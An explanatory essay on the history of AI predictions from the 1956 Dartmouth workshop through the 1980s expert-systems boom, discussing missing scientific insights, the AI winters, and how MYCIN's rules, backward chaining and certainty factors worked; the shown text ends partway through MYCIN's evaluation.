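# The 1980s expert-systems boom and the problem of predicting a missing scientific insight

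## What does it mean to say that AI was waiting for a missing insight?

An expert system is a computer program that applies the rules of human specialists to problems in one narrow field, such as diagnosing blood infections. During the 1980s large companies and several governments spent heavily on these programs. By the early 1990s most of the companies that sold specialised machines for them had failed, and artificial intelligence (AI) had disappointed its backers for the second time. The first disappointment came after the field's founding in 1956, when some leading researchers expected machines as intelligent as people within a few decades. People who study forecasting now cite both episodes because one common explanation of them is relevant to any prediction of a breakthrough. According to this explanation, the researchers had money and worked hard, but they also needed an idea that nobody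 had yet had, and nobody could have said when someone would have it.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave the field its name, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that most AI researchers thought the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when machines would reach the human level. He also mentioned a minority who expected to get there by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of written-down facts.

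Some researchers already held the majority view during the boom. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two senior figures in the field, played down the new expert systems. They contended that the systems ran largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computers had become cheaper, and that real advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

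McCarthy's statement combines a claim about what AI lacked with a claim about prediction. Someone might agree that AI lacked an idea in 1985 but reject the second claim, thinking that a careful forecaster could have put sensible odds on the idea's arrival.

### Basic terms

Human-level AI means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Many writers instead say artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their definitions differ somewhat. McCarthy meant programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people do. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses the term for a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a person's. The wording of a definition can change a forecast. In a survey at a 2006 conference, 41 per cent of participants said computers would never be able to simulate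 "every aspect of human intelligence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, suggested in 2013 that some of them had counted consciousness among these aspects. It suspected that far fewer would have said "never" if asked about machines replacing people in almost all jobs.

Researchers have pursued the goal along two main lines. One, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules that people write. For a medical program to recognise an infection, for example, a programmer writes down the signs of infection, and the program reasons from them by logic. Expert systems belong to this approach. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, argued that a system with enough structured facts would eventually show broad intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's 2021 history, *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future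 of Artificial Intelligence*.

A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights rather than written rules, and a training procedure adjusts those weights as the network processes examples. The pioneering example was the perceptron, which the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s. Its 400 light sensors fed about 1,000 artificial neurons, which led to a single output.

Compute is the amount of computation used to build or run a system. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations.

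### Work, resources and ideas

A builder working from a standard plan may have months of work ahead, but he has done the work before and can count the steps that remain. The house may well be late, but seldom by ten years. Armstrong and Sotala call this sort of task "grind" and think people forecast it fairly well. Project managers often estimate a project's length accurately if they are not directly involved in it. Even video games, which take a good deal of creative work, tend to miss their announced release dates by tolerable margins. Such projects need engineering effort on a known design, and a plan is usually enough to predict when they will be finished.

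A couple saving for a house deposit lack a resource, and they can work out when they will have it by dividing the sum they need by what they save each month. The closest equivalent in computing to their monthly savings is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong and Sotala also count it as grind, because the efforts of many engineers in many places average out to a fairly predictable curve. Such curves can break. According to MIRI, the version of the law about single-processor speed failed in 2004, although the computation a dollar could buy kept growing.

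A worse difficulty for AI is that nobody has an agreed figure for the compute that human-level AI needs, whereas the couple know the price of the house. Some forecasters supply a figure by assuming that AI will arrive when computers match the brain in some respect, such as operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala object that this reasoning holds only if the forecaster has shown that AI requires no new insight, and they found that forecasters often had not shown this.

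A patient with a disease whose cause no doctor knows is in a worse position to make a forecast than the builder or the couple. More laboratories and more money may improve the odds of a cure, but nobody can count the remaining steps, since nobody knows what they are. The doctors need a missing insight, which is a piece of knowledge that a goal requires, that nobody yet has, and whose content nobody can specify in advance. Extrapolation needs a quantity that visibly rises on the way to the goal, such as the height of the builder's walls or the couple's savings. An unsolved problem can look much the same a year before its solution as it did fifty years before.

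Armstrong and Sotala use an example from mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, which has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will settle it. Its age suggests that a proof is probably not imminent, but any predicted date would need far wider margins than the date of a building project. Mathematicians at least know exactly what they are trying to prove, whereas a researcher who thinks that AI needs an insight cannot even state the problem that the insight would solve. Prediction would be somewhat easier if several different insights could each lead to AI on their own, though Armstrong and Sotala add that one would need good grounds for assuming so.

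In practice, effort, resources and ideas can partly replace one another. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue played chess at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Six years later, a program called Deep Junior played at that level with a hundredth of the computing power, according to a comparison that MIRI cites. Better algorithms made up for the difference.

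More computation can also make up for a missing idea, which makes it hard to tell whether an idea is missing at all. McCarthy argued that whenever people outperform computers at a task, or computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, the programmers must lack some understanding of how to do the task efficiently. By that test, chess programming still lacked an idea in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A new idea may therefore be needed to do a task with little computation but not to do it at all, and a forecaster who overlooks this will wait for an insight that the goal does not need. McCarthy himself thought the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough for human-level intelligence, if only somebody had known how to program them. He noted that others thought the field needed much faster machines as well as new ideas.

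### The field since 1956

The outline below draws mainly on the histories by Muehlhauser and IEEE Spectrum.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches AI as a field of research. |
| 1956 to about 1973 | Hopes of human-level AI are at their highest. |
| 1966 to about 1974 | The US government cancels its machine-translation projects (1966). Britain withdraws support for AI research at most universities after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill (1973). The US defence research agency DARPA cuts its AI funding. Many histories call the years that follow the first AI winter. |
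| 1980 to 1988 | The AI industry, with expert systems at its centre, grows from a few million dollars to billions. |
| 1984 | Senior researchers introduce the phrase "AI winter" at a panel discussion, as a warning against exaggerated promises. |
| Late 1980s and 1990s | The market for expert systems crashes and another winter begins. Symbolic AI and neural networks both go out of academic fashion. |
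| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network, wins the ImageNet contest in image recognition with an error rate of 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. |
| 2022 to the present | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT, and investment in neural networks reaches record levels. |

Historians disagree about the AI winters. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh rejects the first winter and argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s. Membership of the main American special-interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. In a later column for the same magazine, Haigh places "the real AI winter" after the collapse of expert systems and describes it as a two-decade slump. If he is right, a shortage of money and people explains little of the slow progress of the 1970s, leaving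 more to be explained by a shortage of ideas or compute.

The two waves of enthusiasm were also about different things. Muehlhauser concludes, from evidence he calls mixed, that people in the early 1980s were mostly excited about useful programs for narrow tasks. The end of the boom is therefore weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI than the failure of the earlier predictions is.

### Expecting the idea too soon or too late

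Forecasters have approached the question in three main ways. Some rely on expert judgement, asking people in the field when they expect the event. Others extrapolate a trend. They take a quantity that has grown steadily, such as computation per dollar, and extend its curve to the level at which they expect the event to follow. Others use a base rate, which is how often or how soon similar things have happened, as the starting estimate for a new case.

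Forecasters using any method can expect the missing insight too soon or too late. A government that expects it too soon may fund a decade of work that leads nowhere. Expecting it later than it arrives leaves people unprepared, which is the reason MIRI gives for caring about dates. Preparation is urgent if machines may come to direct human affairs within several decades, but a society that has thousands of years can attend to other things.

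The best-known predictions that expected too much too soon came from the founders of AI. In 1967, for example, Minsky said the problem of AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Most predictions in a survey about computer chess made the opposite mistake. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. Of the 43 whose answers MIRI reports, one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, twenty-eight guessed too late (eleven of them by 13 years or more), and one said it would never happen. The participants knew the subject well, and chess programs had improved at a regular pace for two decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil came very close to the right year by simply extending the trend. We can learn little about missing insights from his success, however, because steady improvement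 and faster machines turned out to be enough for chess.

A more recent example dates from October 2021, when IEEE Spectrum described deep-learning systems (neural networks with many layers) as narrow tools that "can't generalize their abilities from one task to another". Thirteen months later ChatGPT appeared, and a single network could draft a letter, summarise an article and correct a computer program. The magazine was describing the systems of its day and gave no date for anything better, so this was not a failed forecast. But the description would have been a bad basis for planning the next few years.

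In a single lecture in the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert seems to have expected one proof too soon and another too late. By an account that MIRI repeats, he said that probably everyone in the room would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The transcendence proof came within about a decade. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

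## What did the founders of AI predict, and what came of it?

In a proposal dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten researchers to take part in a one-summer workshop at Dartmouth. They conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who quotes the proposal in an essay on the field's history, notes that it never describes what human intelligence is. The group planned to work on language, abstraction, creative thinking, networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. Only a handful of digital computers existed at the time, and none had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

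*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) says that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but it identifies the "major obstacle" as the founders' own inability to write programs that made full use of the machines. The founders therefore agreed with their later critics that AI lacked ideas, but they expected to find them quickly. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy recalled thinking that a lot of smart people could make substantial progress in a summer, a hope he called "very much over optimistic". The participants attended for different periods and were almost certainly never all there at once. Newell and Simon, whose work was the furthest ahead, stayed only a few days.

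Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that the proposal was wildly inaccurate but would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time.

### Simon's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell published the talk as joint work under the title *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The audience used mathematics to plan production and schedules. Simon called such problems well-structured, because people can state them in numbers and solve them by known methods. Executives mostly face ill-structured problems, in which the goal is vague or nobody has a method of calculation. Simon claimed that researchers had begun to program computers to solve these too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb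 that shorten a search without guaranteeing an answer.

He then made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints.

| Simon's prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, if the rules let it compete. | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years late. |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem. | Missed. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but a person had posed the problem. |
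| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value. | No clear date, since Simon did not say how many critics had to agree. |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about such programs. | Did not happen. |

Simon later said he had been off by a factor of four on chess, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. One chess expert had doubted the prediction from the start. He had seen the articles on Newell and Simon's chess program, and he laughed because he "knew too much about chess", according to his recollection reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

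The music prediction was already partly true when Simon made it. He told the audience that ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was composing music, he thought in Palestrina's style of counterpoint, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. Depending on their standards, scorers might have counted the prediction as fulfilled in 1957 or only decades later.

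Simon's talk drew heavy criticism. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that the critics included psychologists and mathematicians, among them Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming. The prediction about psychology depended partly on how psychologists would choose to work, so better computers alone could not have made it come true.

Simon's largest claim, for which he gave no date, was that machines would "in a visible future" handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. Muehlhauser finds the claim's meaning unclear, but thinks that next to Simon's ten-year predictions it sounds like a forecast of highly general AI within a few decades.

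### Simon's "within twenty years"

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers disagree about its date. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) and AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, from an anonymous online catalogue of forecasts, both give 1965, and the latter cites Simon's book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the original texts of many predictions, quotes the line from a 1960 work. *This week in The History of AI* places it in an earlier book by Simon, *The New Science of Management Decision*. The best date is therefore 1960, and 1965 is the date of a later printing. Simon's twenty years then ended in 1980, just before the expert-systems boom, rather than in 1985, in the middle of it.

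The sentence comes from a discussion of which jobs people would still hold twenty years later. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by doing the work at which they are relatively best. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because an hour of her legal work is worth more than an hour of her typing. Likewise, a person may keep a job that a machine could do better. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some work solving problems that have no set procedure and some face-to-face services.

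Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI. But people would keep a comparative advantage in some work even if machines were better at everything, so the passage does not by itself weaken the technical claim. Simon's other statements of 1960 also suggest that he meant a strong claim. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes him as expecting, in "much less than 25 years", the technical ability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". Simon thought researchers would duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. He pictured a future with more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and fewer scientists and executives. He seems to have meant that machines would be able to do nearly all work, even if people still did some of it, but in 1980 machines were nowhere near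 that capable.

### Good and Minsky

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave his estimates with margins of error, and he revised them. Muehlhauser collected four.

| Year | Good's estimate | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if it comes within a century at all | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, driven by machines that design better machines | 1978 |
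| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not, within the twentieth century | by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 |

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. This is more than human-level AI, but he expected human-level AI to lead to it quickly. In 1962 he also guessed the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

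Good noted in 1962 that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that going from there to a baby, even a baby Newton, would take only more money. Good thus placed the difficulty in abilities that people share with animals, which few of his colleagues were working on, but his argument gave no basis for calculating a date. In 1962 he predicted success in 16 years, and by 1970 he predicted it in 24. Even his widest range of dates ended too early.

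Minsky was more cautious in 1961 than he later became. He said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime"; he was 33 at the time and died in 2016. He did not hedge his 1967 promise of a substantial solution within a generation. He supported it by listing early machines that played games and learned to play them, solved abstract mathematical problems and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. If a generation is thirty years, the period he gave ended in 1997.

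These predictions are famous partly because they were bold. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no prediction of how fast the field would progress, and computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were widely divided. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote of a long partnership between people and computers. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He estimated that this left about fifteen years to use the partnership, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

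### The *Life* article of 1970

The most extreme prediction that writers attribute to Minsky may not be his. In a *Life* article of 20 November 1970 about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would educate itself to the level of a genius within months. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this timetable somewhat wishful, and that many of them said they needed fifteen years.

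Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser had not found a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that the article described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything.

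Some of Darrach's mistakes are easy to check. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey, with the right devices and instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from the earth. According to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

These errors make Darrach's word much weaker against Minsky's prompt denial, though they do not prove that Darrach invented the remark. Minsky's memory also needs some caution. He later said that he had agreed with McCarthy that the date was extremely uncertain, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him taking that view is from 1981. The 1967 statement, which Minsky published himself, is much better evidence of his optimism than the disputed quotation. The quotation still circulates without any warning, as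 in Brewminate's *The perceptron ai promised human like machines in 1958*.

### Why the optimism seemed reasonable

Many early researchers took chess to be the core of intelligence. They assumed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whose 1983 account Muehlhauser quotes, mention as evidence against this assumption that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

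According to a 1994 history by Harvey Newquist, most researchers also at first regarded learning how people think as a minor problem that would take a matter of years. *Will the computer outwit man* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported a difficulty already described by two MIT researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser. They pointed out that a person who recognises a pattern often does not know how he does it, because the basis is "too complex to be specified explicitly". A programmer would have had to specify that basis to write down the rules.

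The founders of AI quickly produced real results. Over Christmas 1955 Newell and Simon worked out on paper the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. As Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, it treated reasoning as a tree of possible steps and used heuristics to cut off unpromising branches. Simon told his students that they had "invented a thinking machine". In his 1957 talk he also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that played a fair game of checkers, and one that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. He warned that successful examples were still very few. Three years later Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, reported that an IBM program proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes.

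The choice of problems made progress look more general than it was. In the early 1960s, a researcher who wanted to give a computer a picture had to print a photograph, attach it to a rotating drum and move it past a single light sensor. Brooks explains that early researchers therefore preferred games, logic, algebra and typed word problems, which needed only a keyboard and a printer. In 1963 Larry Roberts of MIT showed that a program could recover the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene. Others took this as a sign that perception was solvable in principle, and gave their programs ready-made descriptions of blocks.

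The most admired of these block programs was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. A user could type English questions and commands about blocks on a simulated table, and SHRDLU kept track of which block "it" referred to and answered questions about its own actions. Researchers hoped its techniques would lead to programs that understood language in general, but they did not, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even on its blocks.

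Hopes of this kind rest on what critics came to call the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. According to a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, researchers usually met a combinatorial explosion at the next step. If a program has ten options at every step, it must consider a thousand sequences to look three steps ahead and ten billion to look ten steps ahead. A method that handles three steps easily may never reach ten, however much its author improves it. In the 1970s, theorists found that many central problems of AI were "NP-complete" or harder, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case and stays fast as the problem grows.

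An early success can also be a real first step. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that overly optimistic predictions from the same years about computer graphics and databases eventually came true. The fallacy is to assume, without a reason, that an early success will lead to further progress.

### What the critics thought was missing

Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was among the first to describe the gap. At a panel discussion in 1961, he granted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain, if the brain is a machine. But he added that one machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another. He also said that a programmer must first be able to describe exactly what the computer is to imitate, and nobody could describe the brain that way.

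Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer. In the machines of his day, engineers could say what each transistor did, and one wrong connection usually caused errors. He imagined a computer in which a group of components would perform a function together, as seems to happen in the brain. He thought suitable hardware would exist within a decade, but that the design might be very difficult to invent and require "very penetrating insights".

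In 1963 he added that really good translation would need some primitive notion of meaning, which "may take some time and significant innovation". He expected the next ten or twenty years to bring remarkable advances from heuristic programming, but little that was spectacular from simulated nerve networks unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough.

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, spoke on the same 1961 panel and was a little more sceptical than Shannon. McCarthy replied that Pierce's picture was static because it rested on the computers of the day and on practices that were already going out of date. Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. He also thought it possible, though doubtful, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce responded, "These are nice bets, but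 how long do we have to wait?" For comparison, a 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times faster than the 704.

The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Dreyfus argued that people do much of their thinking without explicit steps. A good chess player notices a promising part of the board before counting out any moves, whereas a program had to find it by search. He thought faster search would not give programs this ability, so the early successes were not evidence that the field was approaching human-level AI.

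Most AI researchers ignored the report. Muehlhauser found that those who did answer often misrepresented what it said, though anyone could check the original. Some histories also describe Dreyfus as badly misinformed. His remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess" was accurate for the programs of 1965, but it became easy to attack after the program Mac Hack beat him in 1967.

Muehlhauser expected to agree with the AI researchers, but after reading the report he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when other passages make clear that he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Taken literally, such claims also ruled out methods that nobody had tried. Armstrong and colleagues think he could have influenced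 the field for the better if he had been less antagonistic.

A reader in 1965 would have had trouble telling that Dreyfus was the critic to trust. The librarian Mortimer Taube had published a book against AI in 1961, arguing that Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because Taube never explained why the theorem would not also rule out intelligent brains. Armstrong and colleagues observe that by every reasonable measure the Dartmouth researchers should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, but the opposite was true. Muehlhauser guesses that after forty hours of study in the 1960s he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits that he cannot read Dreyfus without hindsight.

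Even a reader who chose the right critics would have learned only that human-level AI was probably not close. Neither Shannon nor Dreyfus could say when someone would find what was missing. Shannon described functions spread over many components, which fits modern neural networks fairly well, but AlexNet won the ImageNet contest 51 years after he described them, and it ran on digital hardware rather than on a new type of computer. Shannon wrote in 1963 that forecasters extend past trends and miss sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and dismiss the aeroplane as too fanciful.

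### The ALPAC and Lighthill reports

Governments judged the field by its results. In the United States, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a scientific panel on machine translation, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In 1966 it reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the government cancelled its translation projects. The committee was right about the immediate prospect, which was what its sponsors had to decide, but its finding could not show whether a later idea would make translation work.

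According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the Lighthill report of 1973 specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but he opposed research meant to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence. AI researchers had left themselves open to this attack by presenting narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence. Afterwards the government ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

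Politics also contributed to the American cuts. In 1973 Congress barred DARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, because of Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities. DARPA had given large sums to a few AI laboratories without formal competition or promised results. Neural network research had already lost almost all its funding after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple networks had severe limits.

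### Were the 1970s an AI winter?

Techopedia repeats the usual account, in which the first AI winter lasted from 1974 to 1980 and largely resulted from the two reports. The ALPAC report fits these dates poorly, since it came out eight years before the winter is supposed to have begun.

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh gives other evidence against this account besides the growth in membership of the AI interest group after 1973. The group had already doubled in size between 1969 and 1973, and by 1978 it included one in eleven members of its parent society, which had grown by less than 50% since 1969. A conference in 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people. In a large collection of English books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, although its use had stopped growing in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age. Haigh suspects that the cuts hurt a few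 famous laboratories most, and that others took the story from speeches and memoirs by members of those laboratories. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

However, Haigh's figures measure interest in AI, and an AI winter also involves a loss of funding. Joining an interest group costs little, so its membership can triple while the main laboratories lose their grants. Haigh presents the data as a first step. They make a general collapse of the field very unlikely, but they are consistent with a real shortage of funds in Britain and at the few American centres that depended on the Defense Department.

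Confidence in human-level AI fell even as the field grew. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, found it in a state of "explosive growth" and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. According to Nilsson, many researchers found general problem solvers so hard to build that they gave up on them during the decade and turned to expert systems.

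## How did expert systems work, and what were they unable to do?

The researchers who gave up on general problem solvers in the 1970s had come to think that a program's competence depends mostly on specific knowledge of its subject and much less on the power of its reasoning. This idea is called the knowledge principle, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the slogan of the period as "in the knowledge lies the power". According to Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, Elaine Rich wrote in her 1983 textbook that the need for knowledge was one of the few firm results of AI's first twenty years.

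Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon, came to the principle through chemistry. In 1965 he began work at Stanford with the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of a molecule from its formula and its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks a substance into charged fragments and records their masses, and a chemist tries to work out which arrangement of atoms would produce those fragments. The formula alone leaves many possibilities. Four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms can form two molecules, but ten carbons and twenty-two hydrogens can form 75, and the number rises steeply for larger molecules.

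A program that generated and tested every possible arrangement of atoms would face the combinatorial explosion that had stopped earlier programs. DENDRAL's builders avoided this by giving the program rules about chemistry and mass spectrometry that eliminated most candidates. The search method was not new, so the program's skill came largely from what chemists had told its programmers.

DENDRAL still held much of its knowledge in ordinary program code, which was slow to write and hard to change. In the early 1970s another Stanford group, including Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, set out to test whether rules alone would be enough in a field as complicated as medicine. Their program, MYCIN, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible.

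### Rules, chaining and certainty factors

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then draw this conclusion". The inference engine is a separate program that selects which rules to apply and when, and it contains no medical or chemical knowledge. A programmer can therefore add a rule without rewriting the engine. MYCIN's knowledge base grew to about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables.

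A knowledge engineer usually wrote the rules, based on interviews with specialists, and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change.

The three rules below are simplified inventions in MYCIN's style and have no medical authority.

- **Rule 1.** If the patient has meningitis, and the symptoms began at least a week before admission, then there is evidence (0.4) that the cause is tuberculosis.
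- **Rule 2.** If the patient has meningitis, and the patient has lived with someone who has tuberculosis, then there is evidence (0.5) that the cause is tuberculosis.
- **Rule 3.** If the white cell count in the spinal fluid is high, then the patient has meningitis (1.0).

MYCIN used backward chaining, in which the engine starts from a question and works back to the facts needed to answer it. With these rules, it would proceed as follows.

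1. The goal is to find the cause of the infection. The engine looks up the rules that draw conclusions about the cause and finds Rules 1 and 2.
2. Rule 1 requires meningitis, so the engine looks for a rule that concludes meningitis and finds Rule 3.
3. Rule 3 requires the white cell count. No rule concludes that, so the program asks the doctor, "What is the white cell count in the spinal fluid?"
4. The doctor reports a high count, which establishes meningitis. The engine returns to Rule 1 and asks when the symptoms began. The doctor answers that they began nine days before admission, and Rule 1 applies.
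5. Rule 2 also requires meningitis, which the engine has already established, so the program asks only about contact with tuberculosis. The doctor confirms it, and Rule 2 applies.

A doctor who typed WHY at the third step would see Rule 3, and typing WHY again would bring up Rule 1. The engine could produce these explanations because it kept a list of the rules it was working through.

The numbers in the rules are certainty factors. They run from −1, for conclusive evidence against a conclusion, to 1, for conclusive evidence in its favour. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, the engine combines them by the formula

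*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

Rules 1 and 2 together give 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. After Rule 1, the conclusion is 0.6 short of certainty, and Rule 2 closes half of that gap. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.7. No amount of uncertain evidence can push the total above 1.

A rule counts for less when its conditions are uncertain. The engine multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. If the evidence for meningitis had reached only 0.8, Rule 1 would have contributed 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. MYCIN also ignored any condition whose certainty was 0.2 or less, so the doctor did not have to answer questions that could hardly affect the result.

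The builders set certainty factors by asking specialists how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. The resulting numbers are not probabilities, and they also reflect how dangerous it would be to overlook something. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the builders' book about MYCIN, gives the example of *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that infects burns. Other organisms infect burns too, but the specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics.

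The alternative to backward chaining is forward chaining, in which the engine starts from the known facts, applies a rule whose conditions they satisfy, adds the conclusion to the facts and repeats until no rule applies. Given the patient's full record, it would conclude meningitis from Rule 3 and then tuberculosis from Rules 1 and 2. MYCIN's builders considered the two methods logically equivalent for their purpose, but they preferred backward chaining because it is easy to explain to a specialist writing rules and limits the system's questions to relevant ones.

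Since the engine contained no medical knowledge, the group could remove MYCIN's rules and reuse the rest for other subjects. The result, EMYCIN, became the model for the "shells", or inference engines with empty knowledge bases, that companies sold in the 1980s. People used EMYCIN to build systems for lung tests, blood-clotting disorders, electronics and tax advice. It worked well for problems that resembled diagnosis, in which the program weighs a fixed set of data and chooses from a list of possible answers. It was poorly suited to planning or construction problems.

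### MYCIN's blinded evaluation

MYCIN's builders used 15 cases in each of their first two evaluations, and the judges approved of roughly 75 per cent of the program's advice. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, the builders thought this low for an expert program, but they did not know what score human specialists would get. Judges who knew they were assessing a computer also seemed to apply stricter standards to it.

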